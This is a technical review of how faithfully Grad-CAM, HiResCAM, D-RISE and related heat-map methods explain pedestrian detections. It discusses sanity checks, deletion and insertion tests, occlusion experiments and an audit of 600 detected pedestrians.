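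*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit for explaining detectors, uses the output box nearest to a missed object in place of the missing detection. Its examples are everyday photographs, and it uses guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which trace a score back to individual pixels, instead of Grad-CAM.

In one photograph, the EfficientDet detector missed a motorcycle. The nearest box scored 0.13 for "motorcycle," below the threshold of 0.5, and the heat map highlighted the fuel tank and the right throttle. In another, the detector missed a couch with a cat lying on it. The couch scored 0.31, and the heat map highlighted both the couch and the cat. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the detector missed the couch because the cat hid part of it. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would have found the couch but still missed the motorcycle.

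One example involves a person, though in a boat scene rather than a street scene. SSD missed the person, and the nearest box scored highest for "background" and second highest for "person". The map highlighted the whole person and part of the boat. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that the person's features may not have been prominent enough. The low "person" score supports this better than the map does, since a map of a successful detection could also cover the whole person.

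D-RISE lets the engineer supply the true box and the label "person" instead of choosing a candidate. For each randomly masked image, the method finds the candidate most similar to that box and label, and gives more weight to the regions that were visible when the similarity was high. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They interpret this as a sign that the detector recognised useful features and probably failed in a later step, such as NMS. But a candidate just below the threshold could produce the same map, so the engineer needs the saved candidates to tell the two cases apart.

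In a crowd, the method may also explain the wrong person's detection, because the most similar candidate may belong to a neighbour. Its masks are also coarse. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used a grid of 16 by 16 cells, which on a 1,920 by 1,080 camera frame makes each cell 120 pixels wide and about 68 high. A pedestrian 90 pixels tall would be narrower than one cell and about 1.3 cells high.

No published study appears to measure how faithful heat maps are for missed pedestrians. Kirchknopf and colleagues analysed correct and false detections, and Florez-Zela's audit left out pedestrians without a matching box. The published examples show that an engineer can compute a map for a missed object, but not how often the map reveals why the detector missed it.

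## How a heat map can misstate what the detector used

Even when an engineer picks the right box, the right raw score and a sensible layer, the heat map can misstate what the detector used. It can highlight areas that had no effect on the score and fail to highlight areas that had a large effect. The evidence for the first error is strong, because researchers have built networks in which they knew some pixels could not affect the score. There is less evidence for the second error, but it includes a test on pedestrians.

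### Heat on a part of the image the network could not use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained an image classifier that could not use the bottom of its input, then checked whether its heat maps highlighted that region. They adapted VGG16, a standard classifier, so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. They fixed at zero the weights that the next layer applies to the lowest nine rows of cells, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. Each cell draws on a wide patch of pixels, so the top five rows of cells still took in part of the lower image. But the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image, could not affect the output.

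The restricted network ranked the right class first for 66.5 per cent of validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent for an unrestricted copy, so it was still a realistic classifier. The group then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unusable strip. They made one set by joining pieces of two photographs and the other by using an image generator to draw one animal on top of another.

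To measure the heat in the strip, they squared the map's values there, added them up and took the square root, then did the same for the whole map. The table gives the strip's figure as a percentage of the whole map's.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
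| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These scores are based on squared heat, so they differ from the percentage of heat in the strip. A uniform map would score 49 with only 24 per cent of its heat in the strip. At a score of 22.7, the strip holds about 5 per cent of the map's squared heat. The scores also varied widely between images, so some Grad-CAM maps were much worse than the average. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map, which is unsurprising because it ignores the target score.

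This happens because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. The upper animal makes certain channels important, and the lower animal activates the same channels, so both animals light up in the heat map, as the poster did in the four-cell example.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a simpler network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a pooling step and a single layer that computes the score, and all the weights from the lower half of the grid are zero. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value in any cell satisfies

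$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge c\,\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the patch of pixels under the cell and $c$ is a positive constant that is the same for every cell. The expected heat is therefore above zero wherever the image is not black, including the half that the network cannot use, and the bound rises with the brightness of the patch.

The proof relies on the ReLU. Each channel's weight is an average of random numbers that are negative as often as positive, so the total in a given cell is also negative about half the time. The ReLU sets those negative totals to zero and keeps the positive ones, which makes the average positive, even though about half of such random networks would leave any given cell dark. The theorem shows that nothing in the formula suppresses heat in unused areas, but the evidence that the problem persists after training comes only from the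 experiment.

If a woman and a man stood on opposite kerbs, the heat map for the woman's box would also highlight the man, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the detector used him to detect her. Zhao and Chan found the same effect in their photograph of several people.

The engineer can catch many of these errors by plotting the cells where at least one channel has a nonzero gradient. In Faster R-CNN, the second-stage gradient stays inside the proposed region, so any Grad-CAM heat outside it comes from averaging. The plot would also have shown a zero gradient in the strip that Taimeskhanov's model could not use, where Grad-CAM still showed heat. The plot is less conclusive for a single-stage detector if the chosen layer is many convolutions before the output, because the gradient may cover much of the frame.

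*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes another test with a known answer. The test arranges several pictures in a grid, passes each through the convolutional layers separately and connects each class score to only one picture, so heat on any other picture must be wrong. In simpler grid tests, the network processes the whole grid together, so a neighbouring picture might have affected the score.

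### HiResCAM and the case against averaged gradients

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced misplaced heat to the step where Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients. Averaging hides both where a channel matters and whether it raises or lowers the score there.

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the grid, which can hide a negative gradient and make a region that counted against a pedestrian look like evidence for one. For example, on a grid of two cells, a channel that responds to vertical edges might have an activation of 3 on a man's legs and 3 on a lamp post beside him. The gradient is 0.5 at the legs and −0.2 at the post. Multiplying cell by cell gives 1.5 for the legs and −0.6 for the post. Grad-CAM instead multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.15, and gives each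 cell 0.45. The lamp post looks as helpful as the legs, although the network's response to it lowered the score.

HiResCAM keeps the cell-by-cell products. Draelos and Carin prove that this is exact for a network with one fully connected layer after its last feature maps. The raw score of such a network is

$$y = b + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient for each cell and channel is the weight $w^k_{ij}$. A cell's HiResCAM value, before any ReLU, is therefore exactly how much the cell added to the score, and the values of all the cells plus the constant $b$ add up to $y$. Grad-CAM replaces every $w^k_{ij}$ in a channel with the channel's average weight.

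In the networks that CAM was designed for, this replacement makes no difference at the last convolutional layer, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps there. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet classifiers among these networks, so the criticism does not apply to many of the classifiers people try Grad-CAM on.

Detectors usually have several convolutions between the layer chosen for the heat map and the score, and Draelos and Carin state that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show what such a network used. HiResCAM is exact when applied to the layer directly before a YOLO detector's outputs, but the map then highlights only a single grid cell.

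To measure the error, they removed the average pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet and trained both on Pascal VOC photographs. They calculated the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the exact contributions as the square root of the summed squared differences. For "person", the average distance was 1.08 in the ResNet and 0.95 in the DenseNet. Across all 20 classes, the average ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero in every case, which the proof already guaranteed.

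Grad-CAM's errors can make its maps more convincing. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, without naming the methods, and collected five answers to each question. For the class "person", the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight rounder in 68 per cent of answers and HiResCAM's in 25 per cent. They judged Grad-CAM's more focused on the person in 65 per cent and HiResCAM's in 22 per cent. If a detector relied mainly on a pedestrian's head and shoulders, Grad-CAM could spread the heat over her whole body. An engineer would then wrongly expect the detector to find someone whose head and shoulders were behind an umbrella.

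Taimeskhanov's network shows a weakness in HiResCAM too. HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only the bottom 24 per cent could not affect the score. The lower nine rows of cells had no influence, so leaving them dark was correct. But many pixels in the area they cover could still affect the score, because the upper cells draw on wide patches of the image that include those pixels. Similarly, zebra stripes could raise a pedestrian's score through the cell at her knees, and a map that is exact for every cell would then highlight her knees and leave the stripes dark.

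### Replacing the network's weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simpler check that works on any trained network. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. In their first test, they replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others trained. In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

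Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Grad-CAM, the version with crisp outlines, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many of the network's layers were randomized, so a sharp outline of a pedestrian's coat could appear even if the network had learned nothing about people. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced images much like those from the methods that failed.

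One of their measures, structural similarity, compares local patterns in two images and gave a less favourable result for Grad-CAM. Its maps for an ImageNet classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Grad-CAM's did. Smooth maps with large dark areas may score as similar even when the bright patch moves, so the result depends partly on the measure used.

An engineer can run the first test on a car's detector without retraining it. The randomised detector will probably not return the pedestrian's box, so each map has to be computed from the same raw output as before. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a plant disease classifier, shows a clear pass. Randomising the network's output layer and final stage turned sharply localised Grad-CAM maps into almost uniform ones.

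In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three detectors trained on COCO photographs. They tested two methods they had also used in DExT, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, and a smoothed version of each. They did not test Grad-CAM. For 15 randomly chosen detections, they judged by eye how the maps changed when the detector's weights were randomized. They scored the changes on six criteria, such as whether the map still highlighted only the original object, with a higher score meaning that the map depended more on the weights.

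| Detector | Guided backpropagation, both versions | Integrated gradients, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. In Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained even when all the weights were random. Such a pattern must come from the network's structure rather than from anything in the street scene.

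Fifteen detections scored by visual judgement are a weak basis for ranking detectors. The paper also reports conflicting results, counting every method as passing the weight test in one place and describing Faster R-CNN as failing it in another. The shuffled-label test covered only SSD, on sonar images of marine debris, and no method failed it. A safer conclusion is that a pass on one network does not show that another would pass, so the test still needs to be run on the car's own detector even though Grad-CAM passed on an ImageNet classifier in 2018.

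Even if Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests on that detector, this shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that the heat is in the right place. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes these tests, yet it put heat on pixels that their network could not use. Randomising the weights changes both the feature maps and the channel weights, so the heat map changes whether or not it was correct. Even Eigen-CAM's map, which ignores the target score, would change once the randomisation reached the layer it comes from. Adebayo and colleagues intended their tests for ruling methods out, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, likewise classes them as necessary but not sufficient.

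A heat map method that works can also fail a test that compares a trained network's maps with a random network's. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test photographs contain one centred object. A random network may respond most strongly to that object because nothing else is there, and the trained network may correctly rely on it too, so the two maps look alike. To avoid this, they placed two small photographs side by side and trained a network to classify the pair by only one of them. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now passed because it highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

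They did not test Grad-CAM, but the point about images applies to any method. A tight crop around one pedestrian is a poor choice for a randomisation test because it gives the map less room to change than a frame with a pedestrian, a parked car and a shop window.

### Pedestrians with part of the body covered

A heat map can also make a region look unimportant when it matters a great deal to the detector. Galdi and Giot found signs of this error in their 2026 study, *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*. They trained a Cascade Mask R-CNN detector on the crowded scenes of CrowdHuman and ran it on P-DESTRE, a set of drone videos of people on university campuses.

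In one study, researchers used each pedestrian's ground-truth bounding box to locate and cover the head, the lower legs, or the upper or lower half of the body. They filled the covered area with the average colour of its original pixels and ran the detector again. They also computed Ablation-CAM maps, cropped them to the pedestrians' boxes, resized the crops to match and averaged them.

With nothing covered, the average map was brightest on the legs and fairly dark on the upper body. In the table, recall is the percentage of pedestrians the detector found, and precision is the percentage of its boxes that were right. Average precision is a standard score that combines precision and recall across a range of confidence thresholds.

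| Covered part | Share of the box | Average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 86.51 | 57.38 | 90.28 |
| Head | 1/8 | 81.98 | 55.09 | 87.45 |
| Lower legs | 1/4 | 79.83 | 54.53 | 86.26 |
| Lower half | 1/2 | 68.37 | 49.74 | 80.52 |
| Upper half | 1/2 | 35.25 | 30.22 | 59.96 |

Covering the bright legs lowered average precision by 6.7 points, while covering the darker upper half lowered it by 51. The second cover is twice as large, which exaggerates the contrast. But covering the lower half, an area equal to the upper half, lowered average precision by only 18 points, so the upper half still had almost three times the effect. Even covering the head had a larger effect for its size than covering the legs, at 4.5 points for an eighth of the box compared with 6.7 for a quarter.

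The average precision figures call for some caution because they are higher than the recall figures. Under the usual calculation, average precision cannot exceed recall if both describe the same set of boxes. Galdi and Giot may have used a different set of boxes or a different formula for each. The main finding does not depend on average precision, though, because the order of the covers is the same in all three columns.

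Galdi and Giot propose that the legs provide strong local cues, while the upper body provides the overall structure that a detection depends on. They suggest that heat maps may overstate the importance of strongly activated regions and understate that of less conspicuous ones the detector needs. When they covered the lower half of the body, the average map became brighter on the upper body, which they interpret as a sign that the detector can switch to other cues.

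The map also describes how much each part contributes when the whole body is visible, while a cover measures how well the detector works without a part. Legs might raise the score only when there is a torso above them. Covering the torso would then remove the legs' contribution too, so the two results could differ and both be correct. It is just as possible that the map is wrong, because Ablation-CAM gives each channel a single weight and can highlight legs merely because they strongly activate important channels.

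A cover that leaves a flat rectangle above a pair of legs creates an unnatural image, probably unlike any in the detector's training data, so the detector may react to the rectangle as well as to the missing body. This could inflate all the losses, but it does not easily explain why two covers of equal size produce different losses.

Box placement might explain part of the gap. A box drawn tightly around the visible half of a person has an IoU of only 0.5 with the true box, so it could count as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection. In pictures of crowds, other people probably hide legs more often than heads, so the detector may have learned to extend a box down from a head and shoulders but not up from a pair of legs. The fall in precision from 90 to 60 per cent fits this explanation. If it is right, the detector still recognised some of these people but drew their boxes too small.

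Checking each pedestrian separately would help decide between these explanations. The engineer could cover part of a pedestrian, record how much the raw "person" score of one candidate box falls, and compare that drop with the heat on the covered part. Galdi and Giot compare an average map with an average result, so individual pedestrians whose maps were bright on the upper body may account for many of the losses.

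The study also used drone images, which show people from above, whereas a car's camera views them from roughly chest height or a little above. It tested Ablation-CAM rather than Grad-CAM, but the two methods had similar scores on Taimeskhanov's unusable strip, so Grad-CAM may well show the same mismatch. An engineer who trusted the average map might collect more training images of people with hidden legs, even though hidden upper bodies cause far more misses.

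### When a coarse map is still good enough

Someone defending Grad-CAM could accept these results and still argue that a rough map is enough to catch a gross error, such as a detector that responds to a puddle several metres from the nearest person. Part of the evidence supports this. Although Taimeskhanov's images were designed to provoke misplaced heat, about 95 per cent of the squared heat in a typical Grad-CAM map fell on the part of the image that the network could use. In Birchfield's exercise, the brightest point fell on the planted white square whenever there was one.

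A heat map is most reliable as evidence when the suspicious region it highlights is several feature-map cells away from the pedestrian and looks unlike a person. Misplaced heat tends to fall on things that activate the same channels as the pedestrian, so a highlighted puddle is more reliable evidence than a highlighted poster of a person or second pedestrian. The gradient in the region should also be clearly above zero, and the highlight should appear in maps from neighbouring layers and in a HiResCAM map.

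Even under these conditions, the defence applies only to what the map highlights. Birchfield's maps also peaked in the same corner for most pictures without a square, so a highlight alone does not prove that a cue was there. A dark region is even weaker evidence, because pixels under a dark cell can affect the score through neighbouring cells. People can also alter a network so that its heat maps mislead, and the defence does not cover that case.

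## Measuring how faithful heat maps are on driving images

Taimeskhanov and colleagues could measure misplaced heat because they had disconnected part of the image from the model's output. An engineer testing a car's detector doesn't know in advance which parts of the image affect its output. The usual substitute is to change the image where the map is hot, run the detector again and record how far its output falls. Galdi and Giot changed whole body parts, but most researchers use the map to choose which pixels to change. Few have done this on driving images, and the most detailed study of pedestrians did not test Grad-CAM.

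### Deletion and insertion tests

*RISE* (2018) proposed the two standard tests, originally for classifiers. In a deletion test, the experimenter ranks the pixels by heat, removes them from hottest to coldest in small steps and runs the network after each step. Removing a pixel means overwriting it, for example with black, a random colour or a blur. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall early, so the area under the curve of score against the fraction of pixels removed should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the hottest pixels first, so a faithful map should give a large area.

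A detector returns a changing list of boxes, so the experimenter first has to reduce that list to one number, the response. Florez-Zela uses

$$f(x) = \max_{b}\ \mathrm{IoU}(b, b_0)\, s_b$$

where $x$ is the altered image, $b_0$ is the box under investigation, $b$ runs over the "person" boxes the detector returns for $x$, and $s_b$ is the confidence of each. If the best remaining box has an IoU of 0.9 with the original and a confidence of 0.5, the response is 0.45. If the detector returns no person at all, the response is 0.

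The overlap term matters when more than one person is in view. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a workspace with two people and a robot arm. After the hottest 10 per cent of pixels for one person were removed, a test that accepted any "human" box still gave a high score because the detector still detected the other person. The paper's version of the test, D-Deletion, counts only boxes whose IoU with the original box exceeds a cut-off.

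A cut-off and a product can behave very differently. If the confidence stays at 0.8 while the box drifts from an IoU of 0.6 to 0.4, the response drops from 0.8 to 0 with a cut-off of 0.5, but only from 0.48 to 0.32 with Florez-Zela's product. In both cases, the drop alone isn't enough to tell whether the detector stopped recognising the pedestrian or merely drew the box badly. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by running the tests on confidence and IoU separately.

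The deletion test doesn't work for missed pedestrians at an ordinary confidence threshold. The detector's response to a missed pedestrian is 0 before any pixels are removed, so the deletion area is also 0 unless a box happens to appear during the test. Every map, even a random one, would then get the best possible score. The engineer would have to track the raw score of a saved candidate instead.

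### High scores and low scores

Whether a high deletion score is good depends on how the paper computes it. Liu and colleagues remove the hottest pixels first, as usual, but plot how far the confidence has fallen. They plot a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 as 0.6, so a faithful map gets a large area under the curve. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the coldest pixels first, so a faithful map keeps the model's score high for longer.

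| Source | Pixels removed first | Quantity plotted | Better deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florez-Zela | Hottest | Remaining response | Low |
| Liu and colleagues | Hottest | Fall in confidence | High |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?* | Coldest | Remaining probability | High |

The papers also differ in how much of the image they remove. *What Pixels Are Enough?* removes up to 90 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues stop once they have removed an area equal to that of all the detected boxes. The two papers' deletion scores are therefore not comparable, even after accounting for the direction.

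### D-RISE: a map built from random masks

D-RISE computes a heat map from the same kind of measurement that the tests use. It has four steps.

1. Generate thousands of random masks, each of which hides about half of the image in coarse, soft-edged patches.
2. Run the detector on every masked image.
3. Record the response for the box under investigation.
4. Average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its response.

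Petsiuk and colleagues calculate the response by multiplying the IoU, the similarity between the two boxes' class probabilities and, if the detector produces one, the objectness score. Florez-Zela's formula is a simpler version.

In an invented example, a detector gives a pedestrian a response of 0.8 when his head and legs are both visible, 0.6 for the head alone, 0.2 for the legs alone and 0 for neither. If each region is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others, the head's value on the map is the average response when it is visible, (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. The legs get (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5. A patch of pavement with no effect on the detector gets the average over all four cases, 0.4. Because even the pavement gets 0.4, only the differences between regions are informative. With too few masks, the pavement can look important because it happened to be visible whenever the head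 was.

The method needs no gradients, but it is slow. Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 on a data-centre graphics card.

They also tested D-RISE on a planted cue. They put a coloured dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's box in the COCO photographs and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. When they moved the dot to an empty part of a test image, the detector found a fire hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The paper gives a few examples but no success rate.

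D-RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on both tests for YOLOv3's detections in ordinary COCO photographs. Its deletion score was 0.044, compared with 0.076 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), and its insertion score was 0.562, compared with 0.405 (higher is better). D-RISE has an advantage on these tests because it chooses its hot regions using the same response that the tests record. Grad-CAM was also at a disadvantage because its YOLOv3 maps were in effect plots of the detector's output and highlighted every object of a similar class.

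### Where people looked and what the detector used

Liu and colleagues compared heat maps with human gaze on driving images. They trained YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN to find cars, trucks, buses, people and riders, using 69,400 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. They then drew two sets of 160 images from the dataset's validation images and tracked the eyes of 49 people viewing the first set and 27 viewing the second. Participants searched each image for vehicles, pressed the space bar when finished and then clicked where the vehicles had been. The researchers combined the participants' fixations on each image into a smooth human attention map.

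Liu and colleagues then tested the human maps as if the detector had produced them. In most cases, the human maps did better in the insertion test than Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and the two versions of FullGrad-CAM, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. The human maps also scored best in the deletion test for YOLOv5s. For Faster R-CNN, the FullGrad-CAM versions seemed to do better on deletion, but Liu and colleagues distrust that result because the maps' fragmented, grid-like patterns may distort the score. In the same comparison on image classifiers, the gradient maps did better than the human ones.

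Liu and colleagues infer that people and detectors use similar information and that gradient maps don't show it. The maps' different shapes could explain much of the result without that assumption. The human maps are smooth patches over vehicles, whereas the YOLOv5s gradient maps are small spots. Erasing most of a car will lower its detection score no matter which part the detector relied on.

The paper's method starts from FullGrad-CAM's formula and has eight adjustable numbers, which the group set by making the maps resemble the human ones. For YOLOv5s, this raised the deletion score, where higher is better, from 0.448 to 0.566. Smoothing alone raised it to 0.561, which is 96 per cent of the gain. The width of the smoothing also came from the human maps, but a blur contains no information about what a car or a pedestrian looks like.

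For individual images, a map's resemblance to the human map was an even poorer guide to its faithfulness. Across the FullGrad-CAM maps, the correlation between resemblance and the insertion score was 0.18 for YOLOv5s, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN. The correlations with the deletion score were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The tuned maps for YOLOv5s resembled human attention more closely in night-time or blurred images than in clear ones (correlations of 0.71 and 0.65), but their faithfulness did not differ significantly.

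Plain Grad-CAM did poorly on the driving images. Its insertion score for YOLOv5s was 0.020 on images with a partly hidden vehicle and 0.004 on the others. The tuned method scored 0.099 and 0.037. These scores are for maps that add up the heat for every detected object, so they don't measure how well Grad-CAM would do for one pedestrian.

Liu and colleagues do report separate results for people, but on COCO's everyday photographs. Higher is better in both columns.

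| Map for detected people | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.101 |
| FullGrad-CAM | 0.382 | 0.006 |
| Version tuned on human attention | 0.683 | 0.146 |

The tuned version kept the settings it had learned from the driving images. Its lead over Grad-CAM is small on deletion and larger on insertion. This is consistent with *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which reports that deletion favours maps that mark important regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out maps because they restore more of the secondary evidence.

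None of the gaze data shows how people look for pedestrians. Someone watching for a person about to step out might look at kerbs and gaps between parked vehicles, which someone counting cars could ignore. A method tuned on gaze from vehicle searches could favour compact patches on objects and give too little weight to the surroundings that matter most in a missed detection.

### An audit of 600 detected pedestrians

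Florez-Zela's October 2026 audit deals with pedestrians directly. He used the same YOLOv8s detector throughout and explained its detections of 300 pedestrians from PIE and 300 from JAAD, with equal numbers from the lowest, middle and highest thirds of each dataset's confidence range. He set the confidence threshold very low, so he included many weak detections that a car would discard, but he left out every pedestrian with no matching box.

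He cropped each frame to about three times the width and height of the pedestrian's box. He then ran D-RISE five times on each crop, with a different set of 2,000 masks each time, for a total of 10,000 detector runs per pedestrian and six million in all. For comparison, he computed Eigen-CAM maps, which need one detector run each. The deletion test set pixels to zero in 25 steps. The largest fraction removed is 50 per cent in the paper's text but 30 per cent in its list of settings, which is another reason not to compare its absolute scores with those from other papers.

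The mean deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for Eigen-CAM. Both methods explained the same 600 detections, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But D-RISE again chose its regions using the same response that the test measured, and Eigen-CAM would have produced the same map for any class. Florez-Zela did not test Grad-CAM, and its score could fall between these two or outside their range.

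Cropping helps because it makes the mask cells smaller relative to the pedestrian. The mask grid has eight cells in each direction, so a pedestrian 100 pixels tall spans about 2.7 cells in the crop but would span only about 0.7 of a cell in a full frame 1,080 pixels tall. But the crop also removes distant surroundings. If the pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide, the crop extends 40 pixels to each side of it. A detector that relied on a traffic light or a crossing farther away would have lost that cue before the test began.

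The score also depends mostly on whether the map finds the pedestrian, and much less on whether it finds the right part of him. His box fills about a ninth of the crop, so if a map just filled in the box, the test would remove all of him within six to ten of the 25 steps, depending on which maximum is correct. A filled box would be a useful baseline, because a heat map that scores no better has not shown which part of the pedestrian mattered.

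### Weak detections seem to have better maps

The audit's most useful finding is that the deletion test made maps for weakly detected pedestrians look more faithful than maps for strongly detected ones. The test counts a large deletion area as unfaithful, and the area tended to be larger when the detection was stronger, meaning the response to the crop before any deletion was higher. For D-RISE, the rank correlation between deletion area and detection strength was 0.82 in JAAD and 0.70 in PIE. For Eigen-CAM, it was 0.74 over both datasets.

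Most of this follows from how the area is calculated. For example, two hypothetical detections could have equally good maps, with the response in each falling by half when half of the region is removed and to zero when all of it is removed.

| | Nothing removed | Half removed | All removed | Area | Area divided by first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong detection | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
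| Weak detection | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The weak detection's area is four times smaller only because its curve starts lower. Diagnosis depends most on the maps for pedestrians the detector nearly missed, and an engineer who used area to measure faithfulness would conclude, without evidence, that these maps are the most reliable.

Dividing by the first response removes the effect here, but it fails when the detection is very weak. If the three responses are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the divided area is again 0.5, but a chance fluctuation that raises the middle response to 0.03 doubles the area to 1.0. Florez-Zela found this kind of instability in his weakest detections and used division only as a secondary check.

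The last column below approximates the correction from his published averages by dividing each group's mean deletion area by its mean strength.

| Dataset and confidence group | Mean strength | Mean deletion area | Area / strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
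| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

In PIE, the high group's area is 2.4 times the low group's before the correction and 1.1 times afterwards. In JAAD, the ratio falls from 4.1 to 1.3. The difference between the two datasets remains.

Florez-Zela checked that difference more carefully by sorting pedestrians into five ranges of starting response and comparing those within the same range. PIE had the larger deletion area in all five. The gap was statistically significant in the three middle ranges, at 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. In those ranges, a randomly chosen PIE pedestrian would have a less faithful D-RISE map than a randomly chosen JAAD pedestrian about 70 per cent of the time. Eigen-CAM showed no significant gap in any range.

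The cause is unknown. The datasets may differ in pedestrian size, lighting and occlusion, but the groups were too small to separate these effects. The detector and the heat map method were the same across the datasets, so a faithfulness score measured on one set of footage may not hold for another. Florez-Zela recommends measuring faithfulness again for each driving environment.

Anyone repeating the audit should match pedestrians on the response to the crop, because the deletion test starts from that response. In the low-confidence groups, the deletion area correlated strongly with the response to the crop but had almost no correlation with the confidence in the full frame. Matching on the full-frame confidence in the car's log would therefore not have removed the problem.

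### Artefacts of removing pixels

In a deletion test, the detector may react to the filled area as well as to the missing content, as it may with Galdi and Giot's covers. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that we cannot tell which of these effects lowered the score unless the network was trained on images altered in the same way.

The paper's remedy, ROAR, removes the hottest pixels from the training images too and trains a new network on them. If the new network does much worse than one trained with random pixels removed, the hot pixels held information that it could not get from the remaining pixels. The group trained five networks for every method and level of removal, so comparing three heat map methods at five levels would mean training 75 networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the computation required has kept such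 tests small. The tests are also of little use for diagnosis, because the retrained networks are not the one in the car.

Removal can also leave too much information. If a heat map follows a pedestrian's outline closely and the engineer fills that area with black, the detector might still recognise the silhouette, and an accurate map would get a poor score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured this kind of leak in classifiers and found that the shape of the removed area alone revealed nearly as much about the class as the altered image did. Its alternative, ROAD, fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, which makes the edges of the hole harder to see and needs no retraining. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD results alongside the ordinary tests for this reason.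 *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) instead replaces pixels with a heavily blurred copy of the image.

The choice of filling can decide whether a method appears to work. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, using four ways of removing patches. The figures are deletion areas, where lower is better.

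| Way of removing patches | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.355 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.476 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.409 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.417 | 0.512 |

When patches were blacked out, following the Grad-CAM map was hardly better than removing patches at random. Grad-CAM did far better than random removal with attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch instead of painting over it. Grad-CAM's score barely changed between the two methods, but random removal did much less damage once the patches no longer looked strange. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four methods. A purely convolutional detector has no attention to mask, so an engineer using one must choose among imperfect ways to fill the patches.

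Grad-CAM also beat HiResCAM in every row. This is consistent with the proof in HiResCAM's favour, because the proof does not cover this kind of network. The ranking may not hold for a pedestrian detector, since the classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the scans and medical images are very different from street scenes.

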